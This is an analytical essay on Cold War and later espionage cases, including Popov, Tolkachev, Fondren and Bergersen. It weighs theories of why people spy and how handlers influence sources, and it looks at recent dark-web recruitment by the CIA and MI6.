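Major Pyotr Popov was a 29-year-old from a peasant family. The GRU had sent him to Vienna to recruit Austrians for work against Yugoslavia. He was withdrawn and bad at the job, according to Russia Beyond's *How a Soviet military intelligence officer became the first CIA double agent*. He told the CIA that his superiors thought the newspapers contained more information than his sources' reports did.

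Most accounts agree that Popov needed money but differ on why. Burkett writes that he was supporting both a wife and a mistress, an Austrian called Milica Kohanek. In *Mole*, a 1982 book by the retired CIA officer William Hood, Popov had spent official funds on his own underpaid sources and had to replace the money. He offered the organisation tables of a Soviet armoured division for $120, according to Kirkus Reviews' *Mole by William Hood*. Russia Beyond also mentions a claim that Western services blackmailed him after a visit to a brothel, but his letter to the vice consul makes that unlikely. Burkett thinks the CIA probably paid him only a few thousand dollars in all. That would have been very little for someone risking execution, so he probably had other reasons too.

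The CIA study calls Popov one of the agency's most productive Soviet sources. Russia Beyond credits him with providing details of a 1954 Soviet nuclear test and exposing 80 Soviet agents in the West. It adds that other accounts put the number at more than 600, a gap wide enough to make both figures doubtful.

Popov often compared the CIA with the GRU. He said the GRU treated an officer who failed an assignment almost like a traitor, while the Americans had told him from the start to be careful about his own safety. At his last meeting in Vienna, in August 1955, he praised the CIA's "entirely human approach" over a farewell vodka with his handler. He had made similar remarks on other occasions, so the praise was probably more than a parting courtesy.

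The GRU then sent him to Schwerin, in northern East Germany, and he lost contact with the CIA for almost five months. On the night of 10 January 1956, in a hotel in Stralsund, he knocked on the door of a British officer he had never met and asked for help reaching the Americans. He had come there with his commanding officer, who thought he was out for a walk and a drink. No handler was there to encourage him, so by then he must have had strong reasons to continue, though they may have included wanting to see his handlers again.

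For the next six months, an elderly German from West Berlin carried messages to Popov. The courier wore cufflinks to show where he came from. According to the CIA's museum, the agency had ordered two matching sets as a recognition signal between Popov and Kisevalter.

In 1957 the GRU moved Popov to East Berlin, where he worked with Soviet spies who travelled under false identities. He was forgetful, and once arrived in West Berlin for a meeting without remembering where it was. He had to telephone his wife to get the emergency numbers from a notebook he had left at home.

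The CIA also helped Popov's career, at his request. It gave him some intelligence to report to the GRU, and he explained that "just a little bit will do" because he only needed to record a success. When he asked for an American student, the CIA found a young chemist, "Mike", who agreed to pose as a Soviet source. Neither Mike nor the CIA officer who dealt with Mike knew that Popov also worked for the agency.

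### Arrest, a smuggled letter and some wrong dates

In November 1958 Popov came to a CIA apartment in tears and said it was probably all over, because of Milica. A drunken GRU officer had caused a disturbance at her door, and the inquiry that followed had uncovered Popov's relationship with her. Moscow ordered him questioned, and he had to admit that he knew her and then answer questions about any letters between them. By then she was an informant for the Austrian police.

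Popov had his last Berlin meeting on 24 November and returned to Moscow, where the GRU dismissed him for misconduct. According to a shorter CIA account (2022), he passed the CIA a useful message in a restaurant in January 1959, but later that month a CIA officer misunderstood a signal and so posted him a letter, which the KGB, which was watching, recovered from the postbox. A record at the Iofe Center, a Russian archive, dates his arrest to 18 February 1959.

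The KGB made Popov go on meeting the CIA with a microphone under his clothes. On 18 September he passed his contact a secret message along with the one the KGB had dictated. He had written it on eight small pieces of paper, rolled up to about the size of a cigarette. It said that he was a prisoner, described what the KGB knew and planned, and asked for the American president's help in saving his life. CIA officers first took the letter for a hoax because they could not believe that a prisoner had smuggled it out. The agency later concluded that it was genuine, since item after item damaged the KGB's interests. A Soviet military court sentenced Popov on 7 January 1960, and a firing squad shot him that year.

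Burkett writes that Popov's career ended "in 1958 with a bullet to the back of the head", which dates his death more than a year too early. He also writes that Kim Philby defected to the Soviet Union in 1961, but Philby disappeared from Beirut in January 1963. The mistake about Philby doesn't affect Burkett's argument, but the one about Popov is more unfortunate because the smuggled letter would have supported the argument. Popov was still trying to warn the CIA seven months after his arrest, though he also hoped it would rescue him.

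It is unclear how the KGB found Popov. Burkett thinks George Blake, a British officer working for Moscow, most likely betrayed him. The shorter CIA account gives this some support, since the KGB questioned Popov about a leaked speech by Marshal Zhukov, and Blake had told Moscow about the leak. The Wilson Center's *A New Twist in the Old Case* argues that the KGB was sure of Popov's guilt before he went home. The KGB officer who had been investigating him finished his posting in Germany on 12 November, five days before Moscow recalled Popov. The timing fits that argument, but the officer may have left for other reasons.

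### Burkett's six principles

Burkett objects that under MICE, handlers learn to look for a weakness in a source, such as debt or a secret, and use it to gain control. He thinks that over time handlers may come to see their sources as flawed people who need punishment. They also argue about how much "control" they have, and tie it to something they can measure, usually money.

Burkett prefers to talk about influence, and takes his principles from Robert Cialdini, an American psychologist who studied how salespeople, fundraisers and confidence tricksters win agreement. Cialdini thinks people rely on mental shortcuts because they have no time to weigh every decision. Burkett's colleague Steve Kleinman arranged Cialdini's six principles under the acronym RASCLS, and Burkett applies four of them to Popov.

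- Reciprocation is the feeling that one ought to repay what another person has given. Kisevalter gave Popov money and helped him look like a competent intelligence officer.
- Authority is people's readiness to follow someone who seems to have power or knowledge. Burkett says that Kisevalter reminded Popov strongly of his older brother, which gave him some of a brother's authority.
- Scarcity makes an opportunity more attractive when it is rare or may soon disappear. Burkett thinks that a potential source is more likely to act on his beliefs if the chance to do so seems brief.
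- Commitment and consistency refer to people's wish to act in line with what they have already said or done. Kisevalter reinforced Popov's belief that the Soviet state had betrayed the peasants and that only the United States was strong enough to help them free themselves.
- Liking makes people more willing to agree with someone they are fond of, especially someone who resembles or praises them. The likeness to Popov's brother, who had opposed the Soviet regime, comes under this heading too.
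- Social proof is the habit of looking to other people to decide what is right. Sources rarely know one another, so Burkett thinks the handler, and the organisation behind him, must provide most of this reassurance.

### Motives and methods

MICE is a list of motives and RASCLS is a list of a handler's methods, so RASCLS adds to MICE but cannot simply replace it. A handler needs to know what a source wants before he can do him a favour that matters. Kisevalter's payments created a debt of gratitude because Popov was short of money. Popov's anger about the peasants, which Burkett puts under consistency, would count as ideology or grievance in most versions of MICE.

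Popov's first approach is also difficult to explain with RASCLS, since he wrote his letter before he had met Kisevalter or received anything from the CIA. The shorter CIA account traces his defiance to his brother Aleksandr, who had stood up to the Soviet regime and written to its president, Kalinin. Kisevalter may have benefited from Popov's admiration for Aleksandr, but he did not create it. Aldrich Ames and Robert Hanssen also approached the other side first. Burkett credits Victor Cherkashin with turning Ames from a one-time seller into a regular source, which correctly places Cherkashin's influence after Ames's first offer.

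Another difficulty is that Burkett chose cases whose outcomes he already knew. He can call nearly any payment "reciprocation" and any friendly conversation "liking." He uses commitment and social proof to explain why Oleg Penkovsky kept spying as the authorities closed in on him, but Penkovsky may have believed in the cause or thought it was too late to stop. Burkett also writes that the principles make Philby and Ana Montes easier to understand, but does not show how.

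A fair test would need cases in which handlers used the same principles and failed. The CIA presumably has files on many people who accepted favours, liked the officer and then refused to spy. Without such cases, nobody can tell whether the principles distinguish successful recruitments from failed ones or just describe how handlers normally behave.

Burkett suggests some signs that a source is strongly influenced, such as following advice about safe meetings and not trying to limit what he reports on. Montes limited what she would report on from the start, yet she reported for more than 16 years. Popov was devoted to his handlers but could not remember their instructions. These signs may show how easy a source is to manage, but they don't seem to predict how long he will last or how much he will produce.

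### From a zoo trip to espionage

Burkett says RASCLS has an advantage over MICE because it draws on "decades of experiments". Social psychologists have tested some of the RASCLS principles by randomly assigning people to receive different requests. Such experiments can show that a method changes behaviour, which case histories like Popov's cannot do.

In a study published in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. They telephoned women in Palo Alto, California, and asked them a few questions about the soap they used. Three days later they asked whether five or six men could spend two hours in the house listing everything in the cupboards. About 53% of the women who had answered the questions agreed, compared with 22% of those who had received no earlier call. In a second experiment, the researchers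 asked people to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving on their front lawn. Of those who received only this request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had earlier accepted a small sign about safe driving.

These results fit Burkett's principle of commitment and consistency. People who have helped once may begin to think of themselves as helpful, and then want to act that way. Intelligence services have often begun similarly. The Cubans first asked Montes for translations, and the Stasi first asked Gast for gossip about professors.

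Cialdini and his colleagues tested the opposite order in 1975. They asked students to take a group of young offenders to the zoo for two hours, and 17% agreed. They asked other students first to work with young offenders for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. Cialdini thought people saw the smaller request as a concession and felt they should make one in return, so he treated the result as a form of reciprocation. In 2021 Oliver Genschow and colleagues in Germany repeated the experiment with a much larger group of students and also found that more people agreed to the smaller request after turning down the larger one.

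Burkett's summary overstates how decisive this kind of result was. He writes that people agreed when they had first heard the worse option and declined when they heard only the milder one. In the zoo experiment, half of the students still refused after the concession, and about one in six agreed without it.

The two methods also make it easy to explain a success afterwards. A writer can credit consistency if the source began with a small favour, or reciprocation if he first refused a large one. Both effects appear to be real, but a theory that includes both needs to predict which will work on whom, and Burkett doesn't attempt this.

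The zoo trip would have taken the students an afternoon and served a good cause, whereas a source may risk prison or death for years. A method that raises agreement from 17% to 50% for a harmless request might make no visible difference for a request that almost everybody refuses. The experiments therefore offer some support for the first step, when the favour is small, but very little for the later ones.

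In Burkett's example from the Korean War, where the stakes were much higher, Chinese captors first persuaded American prisoners to admit that life in the United States was not perfect, then had them write about it and defend what they had written. Some eventually confessed to dropping germ bombs, and Burkett says the captors got these confessions without threats or torture. But Albert Biderman's 1956 report on the captured airmen, which Burkett cites, lists threats, isolation and exhaustion among the captors' methods. The prisoners may have wanted to be consistent, but they were also frightened and could not leave.

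### What a handler can change

A defender of Burkett could reply that a service asks for something slightly more serious each time, rather than asking a source to risk execution in one step. The source would compare each request with the previous one rather than with an ordinary life, and small effects could add up over months. This is plausible and would fit how Montes and Gast began, but it fits Popov less well, since he was offering secrets from the first day.

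A better reply is that Burkett was mainly trying to help officers keep their sources working. MICE is of little use for this. A handler cannot change a source's childhood or beliefs, but he can decide how to treat him. Even if RASCLS fails as a theory of why people spy, it may still be good advice for an officer who would otherwise cut off a source's money to punish him.

Popov's own words are some of the best evidence for this view. He worked at once for the GRU, which frightened him, and the CIA, which looked after him, and he clearly said he preferred the CIA. His poor results for the GRU don't prove that kindness made him productive, because the GRU wanted him to recruit strangers, which he had no talent for, while the CIA mostly wanted information he learned at work. But he was attached enough to the CIA to seek it out again after months without contact.

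Other handlers have seen the same attachment. Marc Polymeropoulos, a former CIA officer, recalls in Engelsberg Ideas that a source once told him, "really I am spying for you, not the US government". James Lawler, a CIA recruiter he quotes, thought many of his sources saw him as their therapist and looked for more secrets to please him. Both men had reason to value a handler's personal skill, but Polymeropoulos also admits that a close bond can become a problem when the recruiting officer moves on, as usually happens, because the source may then have second thoughts about continuing.

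Kisevalter's influence did not make Popov any safer either. Popov kept writing to Milica, and the CIA knew enough about it to worry. When he reported his dismissal in January 1959, he thought one reason was the GRU's distrust of his student case, which the CIA had helped him with to further his career. The CIA could not tell whether he was right.

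## Adolf Tolkachev: a volunteer who was turned away

Adolf Tolkachev, a Soviet radar engineer, offered to help the CIA in Moscow by giving a note to an American in a car, much as Pyotr Popov had in Vienna. The CIA took almost 14 months to reply. Tolkachev then supplied secrets about Soviet military aircraft until the KGB arrested him in the first half of 1985. The Soviet authorities executed him in 1986.

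The main account is *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003). Barry Royden, a retired CIA counterintelligence official, worked from files that remain classified, so outsiders can't check what he left out. He plainly admires Tolkachev, but he also describes the CIA's long hesitation, which doesn't flatter the agency, and quotes notes that Tolkachev wrote while he was spying.

### Seven approaches

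In January 1977 the CIA's chief in Moscow was waiting for petrol when Adolf Tolkachev, a middle-aged Russian, asked him in English if he was American, put a folded note on the car seat and left. The note asked for a confidential talk with a suitable American official. Tolkachev had chosen the car for its American number plates and did not know whose it was. CIA headquarters decided not to answer. Tolkachev had not given his name or shown that he knew any secrets, the Moscow officers had other operations to protect, and the incoming Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, was about to visit.

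Tolkachev tried three more times by May. In one note he said he understood that the Americans might fear a provocation. His persistence impressed the chief, who asked for permission to respond, but headquarters refused. The fourth time, Tolkachev banged on the car, and the chief ignored him.

In December he gave a letter to a shopper at a market whose car had American plates. This time he enclosed two typed pages about the electronics of a Soviet aircraft. The new CIA chief, Gardner Hathaway, wanted to contact him. Headquarters had the pages evaluated and found the information highly interesting but unlikely to do "grave damage" to the Soviet Union, which seems to have been its standard for risking contact. The Soviets had just expelled an American official, and the CIA had brought home two officers the year before. In January 1978 headquarters again refused to approve contact.

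The Pentagon then unintentionally helped Tolkachev by telling the CIA in February that it was very interested in Soviet aircraft electronics and weapons control systems, the subject of his two pages. On 16 February Tolkachev handed over more information and described the deadlock, in which he was afraid to identify himself on paper and the CIA was afraid to contact a man it couldn't identify. Headquarters finally agreed to contact him. CIA officer John Guilsher telephoned twice, but Tolkachev's wife answered. On 1 March Tolkachev, who didn't know about the calls, delivered 11 pages with his name and employer and said he would give up if nobody replied. Guilsher reached him four days later.

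Senior CIA managers did not accept Tolkachev as genuine until September, when he sent three letters with useful reports on radar and weapons-aiming systems. Guilsher first met him on New Year's Day 1979.

Tolkachev's persistence won over the officers in Moscow but not headquarters. Headquarters had some reason to discount it, since a false volunteer under orders would also keep trying. The content of his reports mattered more, but judging him by a small sample was risky too. He had held back information for his own safety, which made him look much less valuable than he was.

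### What the material was worth

At the first meeting, Tolkachev gave Guilsher 91 pages of notes, with formulas, diagrams and quotations from official documents. In March 1979 a senior military reader reported that the notes agreed fully with what the United States already knew from photographs and intercepted communications. He thought technical methods would not have supplied the new details in them for many years, if ever. Military representatives at a seminar in May said Tolkachev had saved them up to five years of research and development. In December the Defense Department reported that the Air Force had completely reversed its plans for a multimillion-dollar electronics package on one of its newest fighters. A task force was still using his material in about 1990.

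Fischer (2015), a former chief historian of the CIA, believes that the KGB invented Tolkachev. He writes that the KGB exposed the hoax in 1990, when it said that Tolkachev's first request was for a copy of *Mein Kampf*. According to Royden, however, Tolkachev had already asked for rock music, razor blades and much else before April 1983, when his list of requests included *Mein Kampf*, a Bible and Golda Meir's memoirs.

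A bigger problem for Fischer's theory is that the KGB would have had to give away accurate information about new Soviet weapons for years. According to *Beautiful in Another Context* (Orleans, 2025), KGB officers running false sources in the 1980s feared punishment if a superior later decided they had released too much. The KGB sometimes broke its own rules, but the hoax still seems unlikely.

### A salary like the president's

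Tolkachev told Guilsher he was "a dissident at heart". In a note of April 1979, he largely credited this to two famous critics of the Soviet state, the novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn and the physicist Andrei Sakharov. He had thought of posting leaflets but decided they would be useless, and his top-secret clearance made contact with other dissidents dangerous. He also told at least one handler that a key part of his motivation was what the authorities had done to his wife's parents. They had executed her mother in 1938 and held her father in a labour camp for years.

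Tolkachev said he had made up his mind five or six years earlier and waited for his son to grow up, though the boy was only 10 or 11 when he made his first approach. He wrote that no sum would have persuaded him to contact the Chinese embassy. But he admitted he was not purely an altruist, and said that payment mattered to him even more as a sign of how important his work was considered than as money.

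Tolkachev bargained hard over his pay. He first asked for tens of thousands of roubles for what he had delivered, and mentioned a six-figure sum like the one he thought the Americans had paid Viktor Belenko, a Soviet pilot who flew his MiG-25 fighter to Japan in 1976. The CIA approved roubles worth almost $100,000. Tolkachev replied that by "six figures" he had meant six zeroes. He had heard on American radio that Belenko's defection would cost the Soviets $3 billion in new equipment, so he thought several million dollars was reasonable for information about that equipment.

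In December 1979 Tolkachev withdrew the demand. He said he had known it was unrealistic and had made it to get proper recognition. He accepted more than 100,000 roubles, almost 24 years of his normal pay, and said he would just store it. In May 1980 the CIA agreed to pay him a salary equivalent to the American president's for 1979, and more for each later year. It kept most of this for him in the West at 8.75% interest. By matching the president's salary, the CIA also showed him how highly it ranked him.

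Royden concludes that Tolkachev mainly wanted the salary as proof of his value, which explains why he dropped a demand for millions so easily. But he seems to have enjoyed the money too. He later insisted that the CIA convert his interest at the black-market exchange rate, which gave him more than four times as many roubles. He bought a car and, apparently, a country house that he had told the CIA he had no wish to own. He also wanted to give some of his pay to the families of persecuted dissidents, but nobody found a safe way to do it.

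### Cassettes, razor blades and meetings

In October 1980 Tolkachev began asking for things for his son, Oleg, who liked Western rock music. The CIA brought seven cassettes, although it worried that they might attract attention. He later requested a Walkman, drawing pens, architecture books, medicines and better razor blades than the Soviet ones. He apologised for troubling the agency with trivial things, but explained that they affected his general mood. By January 1985 his list was so long that he suggested using his own money to hire someone full-time to deal with it. He told neither his wife nor his son about the spying.

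Burkett might class these gifts as reciprocation. Royden ranks the wish to provide for Oleg high among Tolkachev's reasons for continuing. It had little to do with why he started, so his motives seem to have broadened over time.

Tolkachev also wanted to see his handler in person. The CIA normally exchanged packages with its Moscow sources through dead drops, but he argued that meetings were no riskier and would achieve more. He said he preferred meetings "psychologically", because a stranger might find a package and trace the documents to him. This concern was at least partly practical, so his preference does not prove that he was lonely. The CIA agreed to the meetings, and its officers met him more than 20 times over the next five years.

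When Guilsher left Moscow in 1980, the CIA feared that Tolkachev would react badly to a new officer, but he accepted the replacement without hesitation. Tolkachev had decided to spy years before he met Guilsher, which may be why the change mattered so little to him.

The CIA more often had to hold Tolkachev back than encourage him. A security inquiry at his institute in April 1983 convinced him that he was about to be arrested, and he burned what spying equipment he could. A year later he asked for another camera like the one he had used at home, but the CIA refused because it was too dangerous. He twice turned down an escape plan because his wife and son would not have wanted to leave.

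Tolkachev did not stop spying voluntarily. Edward Lee Howard, a dismissed CIA employee, almost certainly betrayed him, and Aldrich Ames also gave his name to the KGB. On 13 June 1985 KGB officers seized Tolkachev's handler at a meeting place in Moscow. The handler had brought, among other things, 40 drawing pens for Oleg and a large quantity of gum medicine.

### Why a real offer can look like a trap

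The KGB often sent false volunteers, known as "dangles", to identify CIA officers, get them expelled and learn how they worked. Fabricators also volunteer, usually for money. An honest source may look the same at first because he has good reason to be vague about his name and job.

The CIA had learned that too much suspicion was harmful as well. Yuri Nosenko, a KGB officer, volunteered in Geneva in 1962 and defected two years later. In his study *Nosenko*, the CIA officer Heuer writes that the argument over Nosenko's honesty lasted at least ten years and seriously damaged operations against the Soviet Union. According to The Washington Times (2007), Heuer judged Nosenko genuine, partly because of the many leads he had supplied.

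James Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief until 1974, thought nearly all Soviet volunteers were probably provocations. A declassified internal study (CIA, 2019) found that this kind of thinking made it harder to develop new sources and cast doubt on existing ones. In 1971 the CIA officer Burton Gerber reviewed volunteers whom Angleton had condemned and concluded that most had probably been genuine.

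Paul Redmond, a later counterintelligence chief whom Orleans quotes, names four things that can help a service judge a source it cannot meet freely: a source inside the opposing service who can warn it, the value of the information, whether other sources confirm it, and how the case began. Tolkachev did well on value and confirmation. The beginning of his case looked worse, since he was a stranger who had walked up to the CIA's Moscow station chief with an unexplained offer.

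A good false source can pass some of these tests too. In 1987 Aleksandr Zhomov, a KGB officer who supervised the surveillance of CIA officers in Moscow, offered to spy for the CIA. He warned that the KGB would soon send several false volunteers, and it did. Many CIA officers also believed that the KGB never used its own staff officers as bait, because they might really defect. Zhomov's real task was to convince the CIA that skilful surveillance explained the losses Ames had caused.

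Doubts about Zhomov grew slowly. He stopped supplying information that could hurt the KGB, gave vague answers to hard questions, and allowed only brief, impersonal contact. He had claimed that his marriage was failing, but a KGB defector who knew him said it was happy. The CIA finally tested him by arranging his escape in July 1990, and he did not turn up. By then the agency had discarded the reporting of a genuine volunteer, Sergey Fedorenko, partly because of what Zhomov had told it.

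No single warning sign separates Tolkachev from Zhomov. Orleans lists as warning signs that Zhomov insisted on controlling contact and showed no interest in a date for his escape, but Tolkachev also brought his own plan for making contact and refused to escape. The difference became clear only over time, as Tolkachev kept handing over damaging secrets and meeting his handlers. An over-cautious service would not have worked with him long enough to see it.

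### Volunteers and recruits

Royden writes that many of the CIA's best sources have been volunteers. Oleg Penkovsky, like Tolkachev, had to persist. He spent several months giving letters to two American students, a British businessman and a Canadian businessman before he made contact.

A volunteer already has a reason to spy and chooses when to start, so the service doesn't have to persuade him. His reason may also survive a change of handler, as Tolkachev's did. But the service can't choose what he knows. Tolkachev happened to have information the Pentagon wanted, and another equally determined engineer might have had nothing useful.

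The service chooses a recruit for his access and can spend months or years getting to know him before asking him to spy. The former CIA officer Marc Polymeropoulos writes in Engelsberg Ideas that the loyalty formed during this period can become part of the operation. The recruit also knows the person asking him to take the risk. He may still deceive the service by reporting the approach to his own side and then cooperating on its orders. The service also has the harder job of giving him a reason to spy, and his relationship with the recruiter may be part of that reason.

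### Inviting volunteers online

Intelligence services now advertise for volunteers. In 2022 the CIA published instructions for Russians on how to contact it through the dark web, which people reach using software that helps hide their identity. It later released Russian-language videos. In one, a fictional GRU officer decides that his country's leaders are its real enemy and contacts the CIA for his son's future.

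MI6 opened its own dark-web portal, Silent Courier, in September 2025. Reuters' *British spies turn to dark web to recruit Russian agents, access secrets* (2025) reported that people could use it to pass on information or offer their services. The outgoing MI6 chief, Richard Moore, invited them to choose "a different future" for themselves, their families and their countries, according to NE Global's *MI6 launches new dark web portal as UK targets agents in Russia* (2025).

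The CIA also released videos in Mandarin in 2025. In February 2026 it released another, aimed at Chinese military officers troubled by corruption and President Xi Jinping's purges of generals. The video's fictional officer worries about the world his daughter will grow up in.

These appeals rely mostly on belief, grievance and family, much like Tolkachev's explanation of himself, and less on money. Geo News' *CIA publishes recruitment video seeking informants from China* noted that a separate set of contact instructions did not mention what sources would receive. A retired CIA officer quoted by Ericson (2025), in *The Spy in the Archive*, thought America's adversaries produced many more unhappy people than America, and so more potential sources. An online appeal may reach some of them when they are ready to act, but it cannot give them access to secrets.

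People who want to spy for Russia can use the same technology. UNN's *A British military intelligence officer has been accused of spying for Russia* (2026) reports that in October 2026 British prosecutors accused a 24-year-old Royal Navy serviceman of collecting secrets and trying to contact Russian representatives through the dark web. No court has yet tried the case.

Little is known about how well the official appeals work. The CIA said its first two Russian campaigns had drawn more than 2.1 million views, but this does not show how many viewers were Russian officials. Dan Lomas wrote in RUSI's *Poking the Bear* that it was not yet clear whether the campaigns had produced any high-level sources, but that they could at least make Russian services more paranoid about traitors.

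The CIA has made a stronger claim about China, though it gave no figures. Cohen (2026), in *CIA pitches Chinese military officers on helping the US in new video*, reported that an official told CNN the videos had led to the recruitment of new sources inside the country. In CBS News' *CIA releases new video aiming to recruit Chinese military officers*, an official said that more and more people were volunteering through the dark-web site, and that the CIA would not keep releasing videos if they didn't work.

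The claim may be true, but the CIA would have reason to make it even if only a few people had responded, because making it could encourage others to respond and worry Beijing. The claim also leaves out how many of the new sources had useful access or kept reporting. Some of the people who wrote in may have been fabricators or working for Chinese counterintelligence, so the CIA would have to test them much as it tested Tolkachev.

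## James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen: from small favours to espionage

James Fondren and Gregg Bergersen, who both worked for the US Defense Department, became spies gradually, unlike Adolf Tolkachev, who knew he was offering to spy when he wrote his first note. They became involved through Tai Shen Kuo, a Louisiana businessman they treated as a friend and business partner. Kuo collected information for Lin Hong, a Chinese government official. The FBI arrested Kuo and Bergersen on 11 February 2008 and Fondren in May 2009.

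FBI agents spent much of 2007 listening to Kuo's calls and meetings. *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint* (Hourihan, 2008) quotes many of these conversations. Hourihan was an FBI agent asking a judge for warrants, so she presumably chose the most damaging passages. But the recordings are better evidence of motive than most confessions because the speakers did not know the FBI was listening.

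Kuo came from Taiwan in 1972 on a tennis scholarship and later ran a restaurant and a furniture business. According to Herbig, Lin became his backer in China and encouraged him to find out what friends in government knew about American policy. The Washington Times (2008) reported that Kuo admitted receiving $50,000 from the Chinese government. He let both his sources think their information was going to Taiwan.

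### Fondren's opinion papers

Fondren retired from the Air Force as a lieutenant colonel in 1996 and set up as a consultant. Kuo, his first and only client, asked him to write "opinion papers" for Lin, whom Kuo described as an academic in Hong Kong with good connections in Beijing. Herbig puts the price at $800 to $1,500 a paper. Fondren took cheques and declared the income. In 1999 Lin paid for him to visit China, where the three men played golf.

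So far this looks like ordinary consultancy, and Fondren could have ended it by giving up his only client. That changed in August 2001, when he returned to the Pentagon as deputy director of the Washington office of Pacific Command, the American military headquarters for the region that includes China. He now had a top-secret clearance, and he kept writing for Kuo. *US v. James Fondren, Jr* (Faber, 2011), the appeal court's opinion, records that Kuo began paying only in cash and that Fondren stopped declaring it. He probably understood that the payments had become hard to explain. Even if he refused the next request, he would still have to hide the undeclared money.

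Kuo paid more for documents that looked more sensitive. But the two never agreed that Fondren would supply secrets, and Kuo sometimes told Fondren he did not want classified material. Kuo later admitted that he said this to cultivate Fondren slowly. In the autumn of 2007 Fondren copied classified passages about a meeting with the Chinese from a Pacific Command report, put them into an opinion paper and emailed it to Kuo.

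Prosecutors called Fondren's papers "thinly disguised regurgitations of classified military reports". He wrote about 30 between 1997 and 2008, but the jury convicted him of espionage over only one, whose classified passages were marked Confidential, the lowest level of classification. It acquitted him on two similar charges but convicted him of lying to the FBI, and he received three years in prison.

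Herbig thinks Fondren wanted money and perhaps recognition. At the prices she gives, 30 papers would have earned him between $24,000 and $45,000 over about ten years. That was useful when he was a new consultant with no other clients, but it was a modest reason to risk prison once he was a Pentagon official. By 2007, habit and the wish to keep an old arrangement quiet may have mattered as much as the fee, though he never said so.

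### Bergersen's year with Kuo

Bergersen worked for the Defense Security Cooperation Agency, which manages American weapons sales to other governments. He met Kuo at a party in 2006. Bergersen was thinking about retirement and hoped for a well-paid consulting job, and Kuo was trying to win contracts connected with Taiwan's new military communications system, so they had a believable business reason to be friends.

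The recordings do not show a neat progression from harmless papers to secret ones. At a dinner on 3 March 2007, Bergersen talked about American and Taiwanese communications security, and a senior intelligence officer later judged that some of what he said was classified. Bergersen wanted Kuo to pass the information to Taiwanese officials and arrange for him to meet them. He may have seen them as future customers.

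In April Kuo took Bergersen to Las Vegas, bought tickets for two shows and gave him money for poker. Bergersen brought ten unclassified Defense Department documents. He already wanted to keep the relationship quiet, and said that if anyone asked he would swear there was "nothing going on". He could have stopped bringing papers then and lost little more than Kuo's friendship and generosity, although he had talked too freely in March.

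Kuo then asked for more. In May he complained that parts of a document were blacked out and asked for a clean copy. In July he pressed for a list of the weapons the United States expected to sell Taiwan over the next five years. Bergersen told him the list was hard to get, found it by the following day, and warned him it was all classified.

On 14 July a hidden camera in Kuo's hire car filmed him putting a thick fold of banknotes into Bergersen's shirt pocket. Bergersen said he would go to jail if anyone found out about the document, then let Kuo copy from it for about an hour in a hotel restaurant. He had cut off the title and the classification markings, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Defense Department Official Sentenced to 57 Months in Prison* (2008). On the way to the airport, with Kuo's own recorder running, Bergersen suggested that Kuo make him a part-owner of the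 business.

By then, the prospect of a job was a large part of the attraction. In another recording, quoted by the Taipei Times (2008), Kuo spoke of paying Bergersen $200,000 to $300,000 a year in a company he planned to start. Refusing Kuo after July would have meant giving up this prospect without undoing the crime Bergersen had just described aloud. In August, Bergersen told Kuo that his wife had found some of the cash, he had explained it as gambling money, and she had taken half. He did not want to bank the rest because that would leave a record. In September, he handed over a conference summary that included paragraphs classified Secret.

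The Independent reported that Bergersen admitted taking about $7,000 in cash and gifts, including $3,000 for poker. His lawyer said there was no explicit exchange and that Bergersen understood only in hindsight what Kuo expected. This account is believable for the poker money in April but much less so for the cash in July, which Kuo handed over just before they discussed the classified document.

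Herbig lists money as Bergersen's main motive, followed by a wish to please Kuo, and thinks the hope of a career boost may have been equally important. Bergersen denied doing it for money and blamed his drinking and gambling. The friendship was partly false. After the September dinner, Kuo complained to his courier that he had spent $710 on Bergersen, whom he also insulted.

### How the reasons change

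Bergersen's recorded spying lasted less than a year. Two studies based on interviews with imprisoned spies follow motive drift over longer careers.

Project Slammer, the American government study, began in 1983 and eventually interviewed more than 40 spies, according to Wilder. Its planners said in the research proposal, the CIA's *Understanding Espionage* (2010), that they expected some prisoners to mislead them. They proposed giving the prisoners immunity from further prosecution for their offences and checking their stories with spouses, friends and colleagues.

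The Intelligence Community Staff's *Project SLAMMER Interim Report* (1990) describes a man who feels that he deserves better and sees his options narrowing until espionage seems reasonable. He considers it a victimless crime. He is anxious, and may also be excited, when he first meets the foreign service. Once he settles in, the spying becomes "much more bearable" and may even flourish. Years later, some of the men found spying stressful and wanted to stop, and a few broke off contact.

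Some also thought about going to the authorities. Those who were worn out wanted to confess. Others, who had lost their access or wanted to prove themselves, hoped to negotiate a new role working for their own government. None of them wanted to be punished, and they did not know how to approach anyone safely. Even asking how seemed so risky that it could deter them.

The interim findings came only from men, most of whom had volunteered to spy. Bergersen, whom Kuo cultivated, fits them only in part. He did persuade himself that nobody would be harmed, judging by his remark to Kuo that he knew the papers would not fall into the wrong hands. But his options were not obviously narrowing, because he had a secure job and Kuo seemed to be offering him a better one.

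David Charney, a psychiatrist who worked for the defence of Robert Hanssen, Earl Pitts and Brian Regan, divides a spy's life into ten stages. *The Ten Life Stages of the Insider Spy*, on the NOIR4USA website, which promotes his ideas, describes them. The first three are a sensitising stage, a spiral of mounting stress, and a crisis that the person resolves by deciding to spy. The next four are recruitment, a "morning-after" stage of remorse, the active career, and one or more dormant periods. The last three are the time before arrest, the arrest and its aftermath, and brooding in jail.

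Charney believes that people become spies because of what happens to them. He thinks an intolerable sense of failure comes first. It might follow a missed promotion, debt or a bad marriage, and other people might consider the cause minor. Herbig repeats a later explanation from Aldrich Ames, who was not one of Charney's three spies, that gives this idea some support. Ames said he wanted the money for what it showed about him: "It said Rick Ames was not a failure."

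The court papers contain nothing comparable about Fondren or Bergersen. A consultant with one client might well feel like a failure, and so might an official whose friends in business earn far more. But Charney and Irvin define the failure as private to the person, so an outsider can nearly always suppose it was there.

The evidence is also narrow. Charney (2010), in *True Psychology of the Insider Spy*, had unusually close access to the three men and could see each for up to two hours a week over a year. He also drew on his reading about other cases. But Regan was caught trying to sell documents, so he could have told Charney little about a long spying career. Jeffrey Carney, the air force linguist who spied for East Germany, wrote that reading the stages made him tremble, though the website's publisher had an obvious reason to print his praise. The final stages also leave out anyone who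 stopped and was never caught.

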